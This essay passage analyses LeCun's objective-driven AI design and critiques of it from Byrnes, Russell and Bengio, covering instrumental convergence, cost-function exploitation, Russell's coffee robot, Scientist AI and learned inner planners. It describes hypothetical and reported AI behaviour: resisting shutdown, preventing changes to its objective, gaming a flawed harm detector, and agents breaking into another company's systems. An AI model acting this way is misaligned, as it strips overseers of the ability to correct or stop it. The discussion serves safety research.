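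The agents might instead have learned an aim that OpenAI never rewarded. Langosco and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two explanations by how much reward the unwanted behaviour earns, which is high if the reward is wrong and low in goal misgeneralization. To apply this test, investigators would need to know what OpenAI rewarded in training and whether similar behaviour had earned that reward. METR wants independent investigators to be able to analyse training data and run the models involved, but The Indian Express reports that OpenAI limited this investigation to the week of the attack.

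## Arguments about whether an inspectable objective makes a capable system safe

If OpenAI had built its agents on LeCun's design, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could have looked up the task cost, the guardrails and the weight of each one at every step. It is much less clear that being able to inspect the objective would have made the agents safe. No objective-driven system is yet capable enough to attempt such a break-in, so for now the disagreement rests on arguments.

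### What separate parts are good for

In LeCun's design, people set the task, so nobody has to infer it. The planner picks an action because the world model predicted a low-cost result. If the action turns out badly, engineers can start by checking that prediction and its cost.

Suppose a delivery robot drives into a pond. If its log shows that the world model predicted dry ground, the model was wrong. If the model predicted water and the cost module assigned that a low cost, the cost module was wrong. If both were right, the search missed a better route. Each fault needs a different repair. A trained policy does all of this in one network, and its log shows only camera images and the resulting steering commands.

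Byrnes, who has written the most detailed critique of LeCun's paper, accepts this advantage. He thinks it matters that the world model and the critic are two separate structures in memory, even if each consists of a trillion numbers that nobody can interpret. Researchers still know where each one is, what it does and how training updates it. For example, they could freeze the critic while the world model keeps learning, which is impossible if one network does both jobs.

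However, the modules' labels may not fully describe what they learn. A critic can't predict future costs without knowing something about how the world works, and an actor that has learned shortcuts has also learned which results are worth pursuing. Training could therefore spread knowledge and preferences across all the modules. LeCun assumes, without defending this, that each module will keep to its assigned role. Byrnes is less worried about modules departing from their roles than about a system in which every module does exactly what its label describes. He says he could explain why such a system would try to kill people even if its parts were called function 5829 and function 6241.

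### Byrnes's objections to the cost module

Byrnes's argument starts with the drives that LeCun suggests for the intrinsic cost, such as hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that minimizes the cost of an empty battery has a reason to stop people from unplugging its charger, and a curious robot has a reason to get out of a locked laboratory. LeCun could delete these terms, but Byrnes thinks an agent may not work at all without curiosity. Useful goals cause the same problem, because an agent that is supposed to design a better solar cell will get further if it has more computers and nobody switches it off.

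Most people work well with others despite having drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, but Byrnes argues that most people are also kind and inclined to follow norms. Someone without those traits may cooperate only while it benefits them, however well others treat them. The agent would therefore need a *prosocial* cost, which makes it care about people for their own sake. Even then, it would weigh that cost against its other drives, and designers have no strong reason to expect the prosocial cost to outweigh them.

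LeCun's paper offers only a few phrases on how to write such a cost. Byrnes guesses at the details, and admits that LeCun may have had something else in mind:

1. People watch video from the robot's camera and score each frame for signs such as joy or pain in the people nearby.
2. A network learns to predict a weighted average of these scores.
3. The designers freeze the network and install it in the cost module.

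An agent with this cost could get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, since they would look blissful and thank the agent. Byrnes offers this as one of a nearly endless number of cases in which the network's score conflicts with people's values, not as a prediction of what would happen.

A designer could choose a better rule by having the network predict how people today, if well informed and free from pressure, would judge the future the agent plans to bring about. They would reject the heroin, whatever the patients might say later. Byrnes agrees that LeCun's version is easy to improve, but he is looking for a strong reason to believe that the agent won't turn on people. He has worked on this problem full time for years and says none of his own plans provides such a reason. He suspects that the human counterpart of the intrinsic cost would fit into a few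 hundred or a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but nobody knows what those lines are.

A frozen network also has to score situations unlike any in its training, and some of its scores will be wrong. An agent that met situations at random would seldom run into these errors, but a planner searching for the lowest cost steers toward any that make the cost too low. In Byrnes's example, an agent finds that films of happy people lower its cost, edits its own films, and discovers that odd textures lower the cost further. This is harmless until people try to turn off the film, which would raise the agent's cost and so give it a reason to resist.

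The critic is a second source of such errors, because it has to estimate the cost of plans that involve, say, technology nobody has invented yet. Planners with learned world models already exploit these errors on much simpler tasks. One remedy is to penalize anything unfamiliar. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but the obvious versions would also stop the agent from learning new things and doing research, which are much of what people would want a capable agent to do.

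Byrnes compares LeCun's position paper to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that spends only a few vague sentences on whether the species would care about humans. LeCun's defenders could answer that a position paper doesn't have to solve everything, but Byrnes would stop all other work on such a plan until someone had answered that question. LeCun expects trial and error in isolated test systems to reveal the faults in time. Whether it would depends partly on how closely a capable agent's behaviour in a test resembles its behaviour outside.

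### A fixed cost that reads changing representations

The intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed while the rest of the agent learns, but its input is the world model's representation of a state, which changes with learning.

Suppose the representation has two numbers, one for how much pain a nearby person is in and one for how bright the room is. The guardrail is a penalty equal to ten times the first number. Further training might swap the two numbers. The world model's predictions would be as accurate as before, so the usual tests would not detect the swap, but the guardrail would now penalize bright rooms instead of pain. Real changes would be more gradual and harder to describe than a swap.

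The designer could compute the cost directly from sensor readings, whose meaning stays the same. But the planner has to score predicted futures, and a JEPA predicts representations rather than camera images. A guardrail that takes only images as input could therefore score the current situation but not the predicted outcomes of a plan.

Designers could also freeze the encoder along with the cost and update both only between versions, with people checking the result each time. The agent could then learn new facts while in use but not new ways of representing the world. Designers could instead keep a library of labelled videos and refit the cost after every encoder update. This would preserve the cost's scores on those videos, but the cost would no longer be immutable, and its scores elsewhere could still change.

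Labelling is also harder for representations than for pictures. Byrnes notes that if a person in a video is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label depends on whether the representation expresses the comfort or the distress at that moment, which labellers can't easily see.

### The robot that fetches coffee

Byrnes's solar cell example illustrates *instrumental convergence*, the argument that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to stay switched on, gain resources and keep its goal unchanged. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador rejected the worry in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), arguing that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct that could lead to an impulse to dominate. The article set off an argument on Facebook, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces.

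Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered with a toy problem. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and it has a button that switches off the person. The robot maximizes its expected reward by pressing the button, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

Suppose failing to bring coffee has a cost of 1 and there is a 1 percent chance that the person switches the robot off. Leaving the button alone then has an expected cost of 0.01, and pressing it has a cost of zero. LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out a safeguard term, and compared this to building cars without brakes. A penalty of 0.02 for pressing the button would be enough in this example, but not if failure had a cost of 1,000. A ban on pressing the button would stop the robot from pressing it however high the cost of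 failure, but the robot could still avoid being switched off by locking the kitchen door. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such caveats to add them all to an objective.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky for a robot because they may retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

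LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true when the task has a clear end, but a robot that must keep an office supplied with coffee all year has a reason to protect itself throughout. Even after delivering a single cup, a robot that is only 99 percent sure it has succeeded can lower its expected cost by staying switched on to check.

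LeCun's last line of defence was a second machine built only to neutralize the first. He expected it to win because he thought specialized machines beat general ones. Bengio, who was summarizing the debate, read Russell's reply as a warning that these defenders would carry weapons and could have badly specified goals. LeCun compared them to a police force with authority over machines but not people.

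Russell's toy problem proves that resisting shutdown can be the best plan but doesn't show how often it is. The alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout thinks both sides should have discussed how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent learns to seek it, given what people believe about the environment and the agent's likely objective.

Suppose an agent can reach ten end states, and nine of them require it to stay on. If each is equally likely to have the lowest cost, staying on is best for nine out of ten objectives. But designers don't choose objectives at random, and LeCun holds that they would choose one for which shutdown is acceptable. The probability that staying on is best then depends on how well designers can write what they mean, which is the question Byrnes raises.

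In 2019, LeCun also said that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that invents new strategies in the real world. He published one in 2022. The language-model agents that broke into another company's systems in 2026 did not use such a design.

### Costs that stop at zero

In a later social media post, LeCun gave a different reason for confidence. He argued that engineers build machines that minimize costs, and that a cost with a lower bound of zero can't diverge. A machine that maximizes the number of paperclips can always raise its score by making one more, but a machine that minimizes (x − 5)² is finished when x reaches 5.

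The remark is right about (x − 5)² but not about costs in general. If n is the number of paperclips, the cost 1/(1 + n) never falls below zero. It is 0.1 with nine paperclips and 0.01 with 99, and every additional paperclip lowers it further, so a machine that minimizes it always has a reason to make another. A lower bound on the cost doesn't limit what the machine does to reduce it.

Even a task with a clear end can have this problem if success is uncertain. If the objective assigns a cost of 1 to failure and 0 to success, the expected cost is the probability of failure. A robot might reduce that probability from 1 percent to 0.1 percent with a spare battery, and to 0.01 percent by also locking the door, but it will rarely reach zero. The designer could instead have the robot accept any plan with a failure probability below 1 percent. Reducing the probability further would then not improve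 a plan's score, but the robot might still choose a plan that involves locking the door, because that also meets the threshold.

A cost can also reach zero while the things people care about get much worse. The water-tank controller with the wrong target is stable even though it floods the room. Byrnes and Russell fear this kind of failure, in which a machine converges on the wrong result. It differs from divergence, the unlimited growth of a variable, which engineers rightly fear.

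### Objectives as laws

LeCun accepts that some objectives will be wrong. He compares these errors to flaws in early airliners, which might lose a wing but were followed by better designs. In the 2019 thread, he had already made his comparison with laws and said he expected machines to be much easier to govern than people or corporations, because engineers can change machines' objectives directly.

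One difference between laws and objectives favours LeCun's position. A thief can avoid a fine by not getting caught, but a planner whose objective assigns a cost to theft itself gains nothing by choosing a shop without cameras. This holds only if the cost responds to theft rather than to signs of it. If the cost comes from a network that recognizes theft on video, stealing from a shop without cameras has a low cost, and the planner has a reason to look for one.

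Both sides in the thread cited Facebook's history as evidence. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He argued that this showed people can repair an objective when it has bad effects. Russell answered that the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only the stupid would do. He also cited fossil-fuel companies, which he said maximized a fixed objective and had outwitted everyone who tried to restrain them.

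Both are right about Facebook, but engineers could repair the ranking software because it couldn't predict or oppose their decision. A planner whose world model includes the engineers might be able to do so. If they changed its objective, its later actions would score worse on the current one, so preventing the change would lower the cost it now minimizes. Bengio added that smarter agents find gaps in their rules more easily, do more damage and leave people less time to react.

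Russell's remedy is to replace the machine's fixed, known objective with uncertainty about what people want, and to have it avoid disturbing anything whose value is unclear. Suppose an agent assigns an action a 90 percent chance of lowering its owner's cost by 10 and a 10 percent chance of raising it by 200. Taking the action without asking raises the expected cost by 11. Proposing it to an owner who knows which outcome would follow lowers the expected cost by 9, because the owner will veto the action if it is harmful. The agent therefore benefits from leaving the owner in control. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing from the owner's veto.

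This conflicts with part of LeCun's case. A planner can search with an uncertain objective as easily as with a fixed one, but people who inspect it would find a set of guesses about what they want that changes as the agent learns, rather than a single goal they wrote. The objective would be somewhat harder to read, but the system would have less incentive to resist correction.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

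Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, now rejects built-in goals altogether. In 2019 he thought it reasonable to expect people to learn to handle badly specified values. He has since founded the research organization LawZero. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, he told Wiblin (2026) that he finds even a 1 percent chance of disaster unacceptable.

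Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, trace the danger to goals that nobody specified. A network trained to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and further training on people's approval rewards it for influencing them. They propose a system called Scientist AI, which works in three stages:

1. Software sorts the training data. Most text becomes a record that someone made a claim, such as "a blogger wrote that the Earth is flat". Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.
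2. A network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from some initial assumptions and the data. It should explain the blogger's claim as a false belief rather than repeat it.
3. Ordinary program code decides what to do with the estimate. It first asks the Predictor how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is above a threshold.

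The third stage measures the increase in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. If p is 0.1 percent when the system gives no answer and 1 percent when it answers, the log-odds rise by 2.3, from −6.9 to −4.6. With a threshold of 1, the system withholds the answer.

Training has to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it depends only on the fixed data and the initial assumptions, not on what happened after someone used a prediction. A weather model trained on old measurements meets this condition, but a chatbot trained on users' ratings doesn't.

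Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They consider harms that require many coordinated errors. For example, suppose a harm would occur only if the Predictor underestimated the danger of 20 different actions, and it has a one in ten chance of making each mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of making all 20 is one in 10²⁰. A training signal that rewarded the harmful outcome could produce all 20 together, but consequence-invariant training contains no such signal.

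But mistakes often have a common cause, such as a false assumption that affects all 20 estimates. The theorem treats the Bayesian posterior as the standard, so it offers no protection if the data don't reveal a hazard. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes and deliberate misuse from their guarantee. They also set requirements for the first-stage sorting software but don't provide an algorithm. These requirements may be hard to meet, because the software has to decide which sentences in a huge collection of text count as facts.

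The Predictor also just answers questions, while most customers want agents. Bengio told Wiblin that people can first use it to check the actions of existing agents. Later, they could turn it into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal safely. He says similar mathematics can show that this agent is safe, but the published theorem covers only the Predictor.

An agent of this kind would optimize at run time. If it picks the action with the highest estimated chance of safe success, its cost function is one minus that estimate, and the search will favour actions for which the estimate is too high, even if the Predictor is not deceptive. Bengio's design would then need the same protection as LeCun's against a search that exploits errors.

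### Bengio and LeCun in February 2026

LeCun objected to Bengio's view after Bengio presented it at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reproduces LeCun's reply. In it, he describes Bengio's proposal as a system that makes predictions without any goal, modelled on an idealized human scientist. He disagrees with "the whole premise" because he thinks no system can do anything useful without an objective.

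Part of this dispute is about the word "objective". Bengio's Predictor is trained on an explicit objective that measures how far its estimates are from the posterior, but it is not supposed to have any preference about what happens in the world. A weather model is useful without such a preference, so LeCun's remark doesn't refute the proposal. His argument is stronger for systems that act, since someone has to decide what their actions are for. Bengio accepts this, but he wants the goal written in program code outside the network.

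LeCun and Bengio agree that language models are intrinsically unsafe, and for more similar reasons than their exchange suggests. LeCun's reason is that the models have no objective and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. Bengio also objects to imitation, because a model that imitates people can acquire their drives. Both would replace aims that nobody wrote with parts that people can inspect, and both rely on a guardrail that predicts harm before the system acts.

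LeCun's design depends on a cost function that detects harm even when a planner is searching for exceptions. Forcing the machine to obey its guardrails only helps if they cover what people meant. Bengio's design depends on the assumption that a network that isn't rewarded for consequences won't develop preferences about them, and on estimates of harm that are good enough to act on. If his assumption holds, the Predictor could detect harm without anyone having to write a formula for it, which LeCun's cost module cannot do, but it would still have to detect harm reliably when the planner searches for exceptions.

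### Optimizers inside the modules

Both designs contain large trained networks, and Hubinger and colleagues warned that such a network might learn to run a search of its own. In LeCun's architecture, this could happen in the critic or the world model, and the written objective wouldn't govern that search.

Byrnes thinks a hidden planner is unlikely to develop in agents with separate modules, and that designers could largely prevent it. They can tailor a world model's structure and training narrowly to prediction, which leaves less room for such a planner. Another argument for this view is that training favours search only when it improves results, and an agent that already has a planner gains less from a second one.

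The argument from redundancy has a weakness, because each module learns from its own errors. A critic must estimate future costs in a single pass, without calling the planner. Those costs depend on what the agent does next, so a critic that can predict the agent's actions will make better estimates. It could therefore benefit from learning a small planner of its own, however good the main one is. A world model that predicts people also has to predict their plans, so it may learn to simulate planning.

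A world model can simulate a planner without having the planner's goals. For example, it may search for good chess moves to predict what a player will do, without aiming to win. The danger begins if a module's outputs tend to steer the agent towards something other than the written objective, and Bengio's condition on training helps to identify where this might happen. A world model trained once on a fixed set of videos can't improve its score by influencing what happens. The critic, however, learns from the costs that follow the agent's own actions, and its estimates help to choose those actions. Its estimates therefore affect its later training data, so training could favour estimates that lead the agent into situations where they come true.

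No experiment has shown this happening in an objective-driven agent. Researchers could look for it with probes like those used to find plans inside the Sokoban player. Separate modules would make the search easier, because researchers could examine the critic on its own. A plan inside a world model would be harder to interpret, because it might be the plan of a person whose behavior the model was predicting.
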